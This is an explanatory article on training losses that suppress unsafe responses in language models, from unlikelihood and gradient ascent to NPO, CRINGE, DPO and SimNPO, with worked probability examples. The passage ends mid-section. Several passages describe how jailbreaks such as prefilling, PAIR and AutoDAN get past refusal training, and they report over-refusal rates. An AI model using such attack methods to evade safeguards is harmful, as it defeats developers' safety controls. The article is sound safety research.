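# Training losses that suppress unsafe responses in aligned language models, and whether the suppression lasts

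## What does it mean to train a model away from a response?

Training a language model away from a response means adjusting its weights so that the response becomes less probable. Developers do this mostly for safety, because a model trained on a large part of the internet can produce abuse or instructions for crimes. A *suppression loss* is any training loss that lowers the log probability of a given undesired completion. More familiar safety training instead raises the probability of a refusal.

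### From scores to probabilities

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials. The probabilities are positive and add up to one, so a token can gain probability only if others lose some. Suppose the response to a harmful request can begin with only three tokens, "Sure" with a logit of 2, "Sorry" with 1 and "The" with 0. Softmax gives them probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

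The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log p(y | x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

where x is the prompt and y a response of T tokens. Log probabilities are negative, and a value nearer zero means a more probable text. A 200-token answer whose tokens each have probability one half comes to about −139 in natural logarithms. Even a perfectly typical answer is thus minute in probability as an exact string, and researchers mostly compare: one response with another, or the same response before and after training. The frozen copy of the model from before training, against which they measure such changes, is the reference model. Perplexity puts the sum on a per-token scale. It is the exponential of the average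 negative log probability per token, which is 2 in this example, and a rise in perplexity on ordinary text is a common warning that training has damaged the model's general command of language.

Likelihood training adjusts the weights to raise the log probability of given texts. Pre-training does this over an enormous corpus, and supervised fine-tuning does it over a smaller set of prompts with example answers. The usual loss, cross-entropy, depends only on the probability of the correct next token. It has no separate penalty for any particular wrong token, as Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) point out in *ORPO*. When they fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small open model, on only the preferred replies from a dataset that pairs preferred with rejected ones, the log probabilities of both rose together. The two replies in a pair answer the same message and often share much of their wording, so learning one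 plausibly makes the other more likely. The effect may differ in size for a refusal and a set of weapon instructions, which have far less in common.

### What refusal training teaches

Here, an aligned model is one that its developers have trained, after pre-training, to follow instructions and decline harmful requests. Refusal training is supervised fine-tuning on safe replies to such requests. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write its objective as a weighted sum of two likelihood losses, one on refusals to harmful queries and one on helpful answers to benign queries. Like that paper, *Enhancing Model Defense Against Jailbreaks with Proactive Safety Reasoning* (2025) includes benign samples because a model trained only on refusals may come to reject everything.

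Two error rates measure the outcome. The attack success rate is the share of adversarial requests to which the model gives an unsafe answer. Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. Xue and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Llama 3 from which others had removed the safety training. When they used a general instruction dataset as the benign half of the training data, attack success on SORRY-Bench, a collection of harmful requests, fell from 85.7% to 1.4%, but refusals on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 0% to 95.8%. When they replaced the roughly 22,000 general examples with 248 that kept the harmless wording of the harmful queries, refusals on the mathematics problems dropped to 1%, but attack success was 8%.

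One explanation for over-refusal is that the model learns to associate refusal with harmless features of the training queries, such as "Can you help me", as well as the harmful ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives a formula for the general mechanism. A training step on one prompt changes the log probabilities at another prompt by an amount that depends on how much the outputs for the two prompts depend on the same weights. Over-refusal can therefore arise from ordinary likelihood training, without any suppression loss.

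Attack success rates from different papers are rarely directly comparable because they measure success differently. Xue and colleagues search for refusal phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot" and count an attack as successful when they find none. This rule counts gibberish as an unsafe answer, which is a problem when the method being tested can produce gibberish. Other researchers use a second language model to judge the answers, but it also makes errors.

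Under softmax, making a refusal more probable must make other responses less probable, but a small change at the first token can be enough. Suppose that refusal training raises the logit of "Sorry" in the invented case from 1 to 6 and changes nothing else. "Sorry" now has probability 0.98 and "Sure" has 0.018, so sampled answers will nearly always be refusals. Yet the log probability of a 200-token unsafe answer that begins with "Sure" has fallen by only 3.6, from about −138 to about −142, because every token after the first is as probable as before, given the tokens that precede it. In a real model, the weights are shared across positions, so the probabilities of later tokens would change too, but the refusal loss doesn't determine by how much or in which direction.

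An attacker can exploit this by writing the first words of the unsafe answer for the model and letting it continue, which is called prefilling. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, observe that many jailbreaks (prompts that get around safety training) succeed in a similar way, by drawing out a partly harmful answer that the model then fails to break off. One of their remedies is a form of refusal training that puts the opening tokens of a harmful answer after the prompt and trains the model to refuse from there. The other penalises the harmful answer itself.

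### Penalising the unsafe completion

The second remedy predates today's chat models. *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation* (He and Glass, 2019) applied it to small recurrent networks trained on chat logs and film subtitles. The researchers compiled 500 malicious replies, searched for inputs under which the model gave those replies a high probability, and lowered the replies' log-likelihood, alternating each such step with an ordinary training step. This method is gradient ascent, which is likelihood training with the sign reversed. On the Ubuntu technical-support data, the share of listed replies that the search could still elicit fell from 16.4% to zero, and on a separate list of similar replies it fell from 12.6% to 2%, while perplexity rose only from 59.5 to 60.4. The training sometimes also lowered the probability of words in normal text that were frequent in the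 malicious list, such as "you" and "are", so the researchers had to exempt them from the penalty.

A few months later, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) introduced the unlikelihood loss in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*. The loss is −log(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives to an undesired token. They wanted to reduce repetition, not to make models safer. When a model of the time always chose the most probable next token, 43% of the short word sequences in its output were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text, so they penalised tokens that had already occurred. Li, Roller and colleagues (2019) applied the loss to dialogue in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*. They used it against copying, repetition and replies that contradict what the speaker said earlier. A contradiction doesn't come from any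 single token, so they penalised every token of the undesired reply. A loss on a whole unsafe answer can take the same form.

*The CRINGE Loss* (Adolphs, Gao and colleagues, 2022) introduced a contrastive loss that lowers the probability of each undesired token relative to an alternative drawn from the model's own top predictions. One of the paper's three tests was whether a chatbot would answer toxic messages without toxicity. *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO; Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) compares whole responses rather than tokens. It widens the margin between a preferred and a dispreferred response, measuring each against the reference model. *Negative Preference Optimization* (NPO; Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) removes the preferred response from DPO's loss, so the loss only lowers the probability of the dispreferred one.

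By 2025, Zhao and colleagues had brought the idea back to refusals by combining refusal training on safe answers with NPO on harmful ones. Researchers also use preference losses alone to teach refusal. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared one such loss, ORPO, with two kinds of supervised fine-tuning on three open models of eight to nine billion parameters, and warned against treating any of the methods as a complete defence.

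NPO came out of machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular training data from a finished model. Safety work also uses that field's terms "forget set", for examples the model should become less likely to produce, and "retain set", for examples on which its behaviour must not change. In the benchmark that Zhang and colleagues used, a model first learns biographies of 200 fictitious authors and must then forget some of them (at most a tenth in the benchmark's own tasks) while keeping the rest. In safety training, the forget set is typically a collection of harmful answers and the retain set a collection of benign conversations. Success means something different in the two settings because an unlearning benchmark can specify exactly which data the model should never have seen, whereas no one has a complete list of the unsafe answers a model could give.

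Developers can use any of these losses to train all of a model's weights or only a small set of added ones. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weight matrices and, for each chosen matrix, trains two thin matrices whose product it adds to the original. This saves memory and limits the kinds of change training can make. *HARC* (2026), which ties a model's internal signal of harmfulness to its signal for refusal, is a recent example of safety fine-tuning with LoRA.

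### Unlikely, unable, unknown

Saying that a model "no longer" gives an answer can mean that the answer is unlikely under the prompts tested, that the model is unable to produce it, or that the model has lost the underlying knowledge. A suppression loss directly makes the answer less likely, but the other two claims need separate evidence.

How unlikely a response is depends on how the model's words are chosen. He and Glass note that very few malicious replies appeared when the model always chose its most probable next word. For random sampling, they counted a reply as within reach if its words were about as probable as those of ordinary test sentences, and around 10% of the malicious replies met that criterion. The number of samples also matters. An unsafe answer that turns up once in 10,000 samples will probably not appear in a test of 500 prompts, but it will appear about a hundred times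 in a million conversations.

Training cannot make a model literally "unable" to give a response, because softmax gives every token, and so every string, a probability above zero as long as the logits are finite. In practice, the word has to mean that no attack within some budget of effort elicits the response, which is much harder to achieve than giving no unsafe answers to direct requests. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-instruct with a loss that trained it both toward harmless replies and away from harmful ones. Unsafe answers fell from 8.6% to zero on direct requests and from 48.8% to 13.5% under prefilling. Under PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the request, they rose from 8.9% to 14.3%. The researchers warn that their automatic judge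 overcounts successes, in some cases perhaps by more than half, so the exact rates deserve little weight. Judge error is less likely to explain the gap between direct requests and attacks, since the same judge scored both.

Training can aim to make a response unlikely without making its content unknown to the model. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a common misconception, which a good model should be aware of but should not assert. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) designed a method for this in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*. They continued the pre-training of a one-billion-parameter model on data that included toxic Reddit posts, applying the unlikelihood loss to the most toxic passages and the ordinary loss to the rest. The toxic words stayed in the context the model used to predict later, harmless words. Compared with a model trained on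 the same posts with only the ordinary loss, this model produced much less toxic output, and a simple classifier on its internal activations was better at telling toxic comments from harmless ones. The result shows that a model penalised for producing a kind of text can still improve at representing it internally. It does not settle what happens to dangerous facts, because recognising an insult is a simpler kind of knowledge than knowing a synthesis route.

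Zhao and colleagues concede that refusal training "does not directly remove the underlying harmful knowledge", and they describe their NPO term as the part that unlearns it. But that term still measures the probability of particular harmful answers. Unlearning researchers use a stricter standard, which is that the model should behave like one trained only on the retain set. Prompts can only partly test this, because a fact may remain in the weights without appearing in any answer. A more thorough test is to train the model a little further and see how quickly the fact comes back, an effect known as relearning.

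## How do the losses work, and how do they differ?

A suppression loss changes a model only through its gradient, the loss's derivatives with respect to every weight in the network. Each training step moves the weights slightly in the direction opposite the gradient. Two losses that both make an unsafe answer less likely can produce very different models if one stops changing the weights once the answer is rare and the other keeps changing them until training ends.

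### Gradient ascent, unlikelihood and NPO

These three losses need no preferred response. Their data are prompts with undesired answers, although in practice developers usually add other examples to protect the rest of the model's behaviour. Consider one undesired token at one position, and let p be the probability that the model currently gives it. Gradient ascent minimises

L = log p

whose gradient is ∇log p, where ∇ stands for the derivatives with respect to the weights.

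Differentiating the unlikelihood loss, −log(1 − p), gives ∇p / (1 − p). Since ∇p equals p ∇log p, the gradient is

[p / (1 − p)] ∇log p

The step has the same direction as in gradient ascent and differs only in length, which is multiplied by the odds of the token (papers call this multiplier a weight).

NPO also needs the reference model. Let r = p / p_ref be the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability under the reference model. The loss is

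L = (2/β) log(1 + r^β)

where β is a positive constant that some papers call the temperature and others the inverse temperature. Its gradient is

[2r^β / (1 + r^β)] ∇log p

and the direction is the same again. When training starts, the model and the reference are identical, so r is 1 and the multiplier is 1 for any β. From there it shrinks as r falls. The loss gives the model no alternative answer to learn, as *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) notes.

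The table shows the multiplier for a token as training lowers the token's probability from 0.6, its value under the reference model, to 0.1 and then to 0.001.

| Loss | p = 0.6 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unlikelihood | 1.5 | 0.11 | 0.001 |
| NPO, β = 1 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.003 |
| NPO, β = 0.1 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.69 |

Unlikelihood and NPO with β = 1 behave similarly in this example. For small p, their multipliers are roughly p and 2p/p_ref, which differ here by a constant factor of 3.3. The two losses differ more on tokens that were rare before training. If the reference probability is 0.01, unlikelihood starts with a multiplier of about 0.01 and barely lowers the token's probability, whereas NPO starts at 1, as it does for every token. With β = 0.1, NPO is much closer to gradient ascent, and its multiplier has lost less than a third of its value when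 the token has become 600 times rarer.

### Why gradient ascent wrecks the model

Gradient ascent lowers log p, where p is the probability the model gives an undesired token. This objective has no minimum, because log p goes to minus infinity as p goes to zero. Under softmax, the derivative of log p with respect to the token's own logit is 1 − p. In ordinary likelihood training, the push on a correct token's logit therefore shrinks as its probability nears one. In gradient ascent, the push on an undesired token's logit grows as its probability falls, from 0.4 at a probability of 0.6 to 0.999 at 0.001, so it is strongest for tokens the model has already stopped producing.

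Multiplying the figures in the table by 1 − p gives the push for each of the other losses. For unlikelihood, the push equals p, so it falls from 0.6 to 0.1 to 0.001. For NPO with β = 1, it falls from 0.4 to 0.26 to 0.003 over the same values of p. With β = 0.1, it rises from 0.4 to 0.82 and then falls to 0.69, which is still above where it started.

Lowering an undesired token's probability from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁹⁰ makes no practical difference to the output, because the token is already effectively absent. This would do little harm if the token's logit could change by itself, but the weights that produce that logit also produce the others, for every prompt. Further training steps against the token therefore still disturb the model's other predictions.

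Zhang and colleagues measured the damage from gradient ascent on TOFU, a benchmark of fictitious authors, using Llama-2-7B-chat. Their model utility score covers general knowledge and knowledge of the authors the model should remember. Forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the model with one trained without the forgotten authors, and they counted a value above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. When the task was to forget 1% of the authors, forget quality peaked at the sixth training step and then deteriorated sharply. When the task was to forget 5% or 10%, it never reached 0.05. Utility fell quickly to zero and the model began to write gibberish. The researchers call this catastrophic collapse.

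Adding a likelihood loss on the retain set did not fix gradient ascent in these runs. Stopping early might, but the best time to stop varied from case to case, and the researchers found no pattern. NPO's forget quality, by contrast, levelled off after several epochs and stayed there. Combined with the retain loss, NPO was the only method in the 10% task to reach a forget quality above 0.05 while keeping most of the model's utility. That threshold is lenient, because a p-value above 0.05 means that the test failed to tell the two models apart, which is weaker than showing that they behave alike.

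Gradient ascent did little harm in He and Glass's dialogue experiments, but their procedure limited the damage by using a search to select what to penalise and by including ordinary training steps between the penalties. Without such limits, gradient ascent also works poorly in safety training. In a few experiments with Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, Zhao and colleagues found that it significantly harmed the models.

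### What NPO changes, and what the proof covers

NPO's loss cannot fall below zero for any finite β, but this lower bound can't fully explain how NPO prevents collapse. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) credits the bound with preventing collapse, and Zhang and colleagues also present it as part of the remedy. However, the unlikelihood loss has the same bound, and both losses reach it only at p = 0, which a softmax model can approach but never reach. A lower bound also doesn't guarantee that the loss falls gradually. With β = 0.001, NPO's loss starts 1,386 above its minimum, and training would behave almost exactly like gradient ascent until the loss had fallen a very long way.

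The limit is easy to derive. Write u for log r, so that the loss is (2/β) log(1 + e^(βu)). For small β this is approximately

(2/β) log 2 + u

The first term is a constant, which has no effect on training, and u is log p minus another constant, so only the gradient ascent loss remains. This is easier to see from the gradient, because r^β tends to 1 as β tends to 0, and the multiplier then stays at 1. In a small classification experiment, Zhang and colleagues also found that NPO's path approached that of gradient ascent as they reduced β.

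The descent slows because the multiplier shrinks. Once p is small, gradient ascent lowers the token's logit by about the same amount at every step, whereas NPO's steps shrink in proportion to p^β. With NPO, each further unit of fall in log p therefore takes e^β times as many steps as the one before, a factor of 2.7 for β = 1 and only 1.1 for β = 0.1. Log p never stops falling, but its total fall grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. Unlikelihood behaves in this respect like NPO with β = 1.

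Zhang and colleagues proved a version of this result for logistic regression, a single-layer model that chooses between two classes. They assumed plain gradient descent, no more forget examples than input dimensions, and inputs nearly at right angles to one another, so that a step on one example hardly affects the rest. Under these conditions, gradient ascent changes the model's scores on the forget set in proportion to the number of steps, while NPO changes them in proportion to the logarithm of that number. This is why the paper describes NPO's progress towards collapse as exponentially slower.

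The theorem does not apply directly to language models. Its assumption about the inputs removes the interference between examples that makes collapse harmful, and it does not cover a retain set. The TOFU runs also used AdamW, an optimiser that rescales its steps according to the recent size of the gradients. If the multipliers of all the forget examples shrank together and no other loss were present, AdamW would largely undo the shrinkage, but it can't undo differences between examples, or between the forget loss and the retain loss. So in practice, much of NPO's advantage probably comes from the remaining answers and the retain set accounting for more of each step as some answers become rare. The measured stability on TOFU is good evidence that NPO works better than gradient ascent there, but the proof explains only part of the stability.

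### CRINGE and DPO

A contrastive loss has a different direction, because it pushes something up while it pushes the undesired text down. CRINGE does this at every token of an undesired answer. Its data are texts labelled as good or bad, which need not come in pairs. Adolphs and colleagues train on the good texts with ordinary cross-entropy. For each token of a bad text, they take the model's k most probable tokens at that position, leave out the undesired one, and draw an alternative from the rest according to the model's own probabilities. With s⁻ for the logit of the undesired token and s⁺ for that of the alternative, the loss is

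L = log(1 + exp(s⁻ − s⁺))

and its gradient is

σ(s⁻ − s⁺) (∇s⁻ − ∇s⁺)

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Suppose that the candidates are again "Sure" with a logit of 2, "Sorry" with 1 and "The" with 0, and that "Sure" is undesired. The alternative will be "Sorry" with probability 0.73 and "The" with probability 0.27. If it is "Sorry", the multiplier is σ(1), or 0.73, and the loss pushes the two logits in opposite directions with equal force. By the time "Sure" has fallen three units below "Sorry", the multiplier is 0.05. CRINGE thus stops pushing when the undesired token ranks well below its rivals, whatever its absolute probability.

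CRINGE's effect depends on the model's likely alternatives to the penalized token. In a model that readily answers harmful requests, a likely alternative to "Sure" is "Certainly", which CRINGE would then make more probable. Adolphs and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a model good enough to supply reasonable candidates.

The researchers tested CRINGE on a chatbot with 400 million parameters that had to reply to toxic Wikipedia comments. A safety classifier rated 59.4% of the original model's replies as safe, compared with 86.7% after unlikelihood training and 94.5% after one round of CRINGE. In ordinary conversation, the two methods produced replies that overlapped equally with human replies. Further rounds of CRINGE, in which the model also trained on its own labelled replies, raised the share of safe replies to 99.9%. This last gain warrants some caution because the same classifier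 labelled the replies for training and scored the results, although the researchers report that a separate toxicity service confirmed the pattern. The problem doesn't affect the comparison between unlikelihood training and the first round of CRINGE.

DPO needs pairs: a prompt with two responses, one of which a person or another judge preferred. In safety training the preferred one is typically a refusal. Rafailov and colleagues derived the loss from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to earn a high reward R while paying a penalty, scaled by β, for departing from the reference model. The best possible model under this arrangement gives each response a probability proportional to p_ref exp(R/β). Turned round, the formula expresses the reward through the model's own probabilities:

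R = β log(p / p_ref) + a term that is the same for all responses to the prompt

A standard model of human choice, the Bradley–Terry model, takes the chance that a person prefers one response over another to be σ of the difference between their rewards. The common term cancels in the difference. Fitting the formula to the recorded preferences by maximum likelihood then gives

L = −log σ(β log r_w − β log r_l)

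where r_w and r_l are the probability ratios of the preferred and the dispreferred response. The gradient is

−β σ(β log r_l − β log r_w) (∇log p_w − ∇log p_l)

In DPO, the same multiplier scales the push that raises the refusal's probability and the push that lowers the dispreferred answer's, and it depends only on the margin, log r_w − log r_l. At the start of training the margin is zero and this sigmoid factor is 0.5. Suppose β = 0.1, the default in the paper, and the dispreferred answer has 200 tokens. If the probability of every token in that answer falls from 0.5 to 0.39 while the refusal's probability stays the same, the margin rises to 50 and the factor drops to 0.007. DPO has then nearly stopped raising the refusal's probability, even though that probability has not increased. Zhao and colleagues consider this a serious flaw in safety training, which aims for a model that reliably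 refuses, and it is one reason their own method gives the refusal a separate loss.

The multiplier also protects the model. Without it, DPO reduces to likelihood training on the preferred response plus gradient ascent on the rejected one. Rafailov and colleagues report that this unweighted version can make a language model degenerate, which is consistent with the TOFU results.

A smaller β makes DPO suppress harmful answers further before its effect fades, because the margin must be wider to reduce the loss by the same amount. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, trained Mistral-7B-Instruct with DPO on 100 harmful requests and 1,000 harmless dialogues, once with a large β and once with a small β. In a model trained only on the harmless dialogues, the harmful answers had a perplexity of 1.96, equivalent to a typical token probability of about one half. The large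 β raised the perplexity to 82.7 and the small β raised it to 20 million. Attack success under AutoDAN, a method that refines jailbreak prompts automatically, was 95% without safety training, 21% with the large β and zero with the small β. Refusals of harmless but suspicious-looking questions rose from 2.8% without safety training to 17.6% with the large β and 24.4% with the small β.

CRINGE is equivalent to DPO applied to a single token, with β = 1, no reference model and a preferred token that the model itself supplies. This is because two tokens at the same position share a softmax denominator, so the difference between their logits, s⁺ − s⁻, equals the difference between their log probabilities. Zhao and colleagues treat each response as a single token and show that, because of the shared denominator, DPO directly changes only the logits of the two responses being compared, not the logit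 of any third response. For longer responses, this holds exactly only at the first token where the two differ, because after that the preceding words differ and so do the denominators.

### Penalising tokens or whole answers

Most tokens in an unsafe answer are harmless. A recipe for a poison contains the name of a chemical and a quantity or two, along with many ordinary words like "the", "then" and "into". A loss that penalizes the full answer makes all of these tokens less likely after the prompt it was trained on. This change may stay confined to such prompts, or it may spread to normal text, as it did for some common words in He and Glass's experiments.

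The losses differ in which tokens they push down hardest at first. Suppose an answer contains a predictable word with probability 0.99 and the name of a chemical with probability 0.05. Unlikelihood, applied token by token, pushes on their logits with strengths of 0.99 and 0.05, so it mainly suppresses the predictable word, which is likely to be grammatical filler. Gradient ascent pushes with strengths of 0.01 and 0.95, so it starts with the more informative chemical name. This advantage is temporary, because gradient ascent eventually pushes every token at close to full strength. Across a whole answer, the losses no longer share one gradient direction, because the total gradient is a sum over tokens and a loss that gives each token its own multiplier changes their relative weights.

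Unlikelihood has to work token by token. A 200-token answer whose tokens each have probability one half has a total probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹, and a multiplier that small would produce effectively no training. Welleck and colleagues' sequence-level version of the loss is still a sum of token penalties, but it penalises tokens in the model's own continuation of a text. Because their target was repetition, a simple rule could pick out the tokens in repeated phrases and leave harmless tokens alone. No comparable rule marks the dangerous words in a set of instructions. Even for toxic posts, Wang and colleagues needed labels to identify the passages to penalise.

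NPO can handle a whole answer, however improbable it was to begin with, because it measures how far the answer's probability has fallen from its value under the reference model. A single multiplier then applies to all the tokens. Small changes per token compound over a long text, so the choice of β is more delicate than the single-token table suggests. If each token in a 200-token answer falls from 0.5 to 0.45, the answer becomes about 1.4 billion times less likely. With β = 1, the multiplier is then almost zero and NPO has all but stopped lowering the answer's probability, even though each token is nearly as probable as before. With β = 0.1, the multiplier is still 0.22.

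A sequence-level loss is also indifferent to where the fall occurs. The first token alone could supply the same reduction by dropping from 0.5 to about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰, with all the others unchanged. The loss would have the same value, but the model would be wide open to prefilling. In one variant of their method, Zhao and colleagues therefore apply NPO to each token separately:

L = Σ_t (2/β) log(1 + r_t^β)

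Here r_t is the ratio for token t given the prompt and the preceding part of the harmful answer. If the ratio collapses at the first token, this no longer weakens the pressure to lower it at the second. The drawback is that the loss must also lower the ratio for each harmless token in the answer separately.

In the Mistral experiment with DPO, a sequence-level loss already lowered the probability of ordinary words. A perplexity of 20 million means the average token lost about 16 units of log probability, and a few chemical names could hardly account for that. Yet the model scored 59.0 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 59.7 without safety training. With harmless dialogues in the training data, it evidently learned to limit most of the change to harmful contexts. The rise in over-refusal suggests that it also treated some harmless requests as harmful.

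### Correcting for length

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, trace two weaknesses of NPO to its reference model. First, r starts at 1 for every example, and so does the multiplier, so NPO begins as plain gradient ascent that treats all examples alike. Second, NPO rewards distance from the reference model even on text that the reference model barely knew. It pushes nearly forgotten answers much further than necessary and may not push memorized ones far enough. The researchers expect long answers to be easier to unlearn, because the long text that models produce tends to be of lower quality.

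Their alternative, SimNPO, drops the reference model and divides the log probability of the answer by its number of tokens, n. Let q = p^(1/n), which is the typical (geometric mean) probability of a token in the answer. In its simplest form the loss is

L = (2/β) log(1 + q^β)

with the gradient

(1/n) [2q^β / (1 + q^β)] ∇log p

The factor 1/n turns the sum over tokens into an average, so a long answer no longer dominates a training step merely because it is long. The second factor depends on how probable the answer's tokens are now, and no longer on how probable they were before training. In the example where every token falls from 0.5 to 0.45, this second factor falls from 0.67 to 0.62 with β = 1, whereas NPO's multiplier at the same β has already vanished. The second factor falls to 0.18 only when the typical token probability reaches 0.1, whether the answer has 20 tokens or 2,000.

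On the TOFU task of forgetting 5% of the invented authors, Fan and colleagues report that their method achieves better forget quality than NPO. The improvement appeared on the strongly memorised examples, where NPO left the model less like one that had never seen the data. TOFU tests forgetting of invented biographies, so the result may not hold for harmful answers.

The choice between the two measures matters a good deal for a model that already refuses. In the earlier example, where refusal training made only the opening "Sure" unlikely, the typical token probability of the 200-token answer fell only from 0.50 to 0.49. SimNPO would train against that answer almost as strongly as if the model had never learned to refuse. NPO would also start at full strength, but its effect would fade after one token's probability dropped by a similar amount again, provided β was large enough.

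## Where does the removed probability go?

Under softmax, any probability a suppression loss removes from an unsafe token must go to other tokens. Gradient ascent, unlikelihood and NPO don't specify which ones. The loss is the same whether the model now refuses, gives the same unsafe answer in different words or writes gibberish. Where the probability goes depends on which alternatives were already likely and on how the model's weights link one token to another.

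### A worked example

Suppose the response to a harmful request can begin with "Sure" (probability 0.60), "Here" (0.25), "Sorry" (0.10) or a nonsense token (0.05). "Here" also begins compliance, as in "Here are the steps". One gradient-ascent step of size 1 against "Sure", applied directly to the logits, lowers the logit of "Sure" by 1 − 0.60, or 0.40. It also raises every other logit by that token's own probability, because each of them appears in the softmax denominator. The new probabilities are about 0.454 for "Sure", 0.362 for "Here", 0.125 for "Sorry" and 0.059 for the nonsense token.

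The probability of "Sure" has fallen by 0.146. About 77% of that went to "Here" and about 17% to the refusal, so the chance that the model starts to comply has only fallen from 0.85 to 0.82. If only the logit of "Sure" had changed, the other tokens would have shared the freed probability in proportion to their existing probabilities, and "Here" would have received 62.5%. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) points out that gradient ascent can make a target improbable either by lowering its logit or by raising the others. In this example it does both. Lowering the logit of "Sure" would alone reduce its probability to 0.50, and raising the other logits accounts for the remaining drop.

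Repeating the step makes the split more lopsided:

| Token | Start | After 1 step | After 3 steps | After 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.600 | 0.454 | 0.102 | 0.004 |
| "Here" | 0.250 | 0.362 | 0.712 | 0.934 |
| "Sorry" | 0.100 | 0.125 | 0.132 | 0.045 |
| Nonsense | 0.050 | 0.059 | 0.054 | 0.016 |

After five steps, "Sure" has almost disappeared, but the probability that the model complies has risen from 0.85 to 0.94, and the probability of the refusal has fallen by more than half. With small steps, unlikelihood and NPO move the probabilities along the same path as gradient ascent, but they slow down as "Sure" becomes rare.

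An ordinary likelihood step of the same size on "Sorry", starting from the same probabilities, raises that refusal to 0.30 and lowers "Sure" to 0.40 and "Here" to 0.24. In this example, one step of training toward the refusal lowers "Sure" more than one step of training against "Sure" does, and it also lowers "Here", the other unsafe opening.

### The squeezing effect

When a step of gradient ascent lowers the probability of one output, the removed probability moves towards the outputs that were already the most likely. Many of the less likely outputs also lose probability, even though the loss has no term for them. Ren and Sutherland (2024) call this the squeezing effect in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*.

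Ren's thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), explains that squeezing is worse when the penalised output was already improbable. In the four-token example, suppose the step penalises the nonsense token instead. Its probability falls from 0.05 to 0.013, which frees less than 0.04, but "Sure" rises by 0.11, to 0.71. The rest of that increase comes from "Here" and "Sorry". The refusal, "Sorry", drops from 0.10 to 0.07 because of a penalty on an unrelated token.

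This matters for DPO because its dispreferred responses often come from another model or a human writer, and the model being trained may already have been unlikely to produce them. Ren and Sutherland use squeezing to explain why running DPO for too long on such data makes even the desired outputs less likely. Responses sampled from the model itself are more probable, so penalising them squeezes less. The thesis also describes a remedy in which the model is trained on both responses with the ordinary likelihood loss before DPO, so that the dispreferred one is no longer improbable. In safety training, that would mean first teaching the model the harmful answers, which few developers would want to do.

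*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) gives a similar explanation for models that take images as well as text, attributing squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected answers that the model already ranks low. DPO's multiplier is small for these pairs, but often not small enough to stop the push against the rejected answer. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) instead examines the curvature of the loss. In its analysis, the push against rejected answers makes errors grow fastest in the directions where the loss curves most sharply, and an optimiser that penalises sharp curvature reduces the effect.

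Squeezing can sometimes help safety. If a model already opens with a refusal 90% of the time, penalizing "Sure" makes a refusal even more likely. The risk is greater further into a harmful answer, where the preceding words are already harmful and the most likely alternatives to the next word are probably other ways of continuing it.

Unlearning experiments support this worry. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) sampled responses from the original model, grouped them into bands by probability, and tracked each band during training. The most probable band held the responses closest in meaning to the answer being removed. Both gradient ascent and NPO at first made that band more likely. Its probability later collapsed under gradient ascent, along with much else, but under NPO it stayed on the paraphrases. NPO's stability can therefore preserve the content that training was meant to suppress,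 and a test that looks only for the original wording would miss it.

The part of DPO that lowers the probability of dispreferred responses also seems to do little by itself to move a model towards its target behaviour. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separated this part from the part that raises the probability of preferred responses while training Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on general preference data. Raising preferred responses accounted for most of the model's movement towards the target behaviour. Lowering dispreferred responses had no clear effect of this kind on data like the training set, though it did influence behaviour on unfamiliar data later in training.

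### Likelihood displacement

In DPO, the freed probability often doesn't go to the preferred response. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term likelihood displacement for cases in which the preferred response's log probability falls while the loss improves. This can happen because the margin between the two responses' log probabilities also grows when both fall and the dispreferred response's falls faster. The paper calls displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

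Squeezing through the softmax can't explain displacement when each response is a single token. In that case DPO raises one logit, lowers the other by the same amount and leaves the rest alone, so the preferred token has to gain. The cause lies one layer further down. A model turns the text so far into a vector h, its hidden embedding, and stores another vector W for each token, the token's unembedding. A token's logit is the inner product of its W with h. Razin and colleagues prove that if h stays fixed, the preferred token's probability cannot fall. In real training h moves too, in the direction

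W₊ − W₋

where W₊ belongs to the preferred token and W₋ to the dispreferred one. This movement changes the logit of every token z in proportion to the inner product of W_z with that difference.

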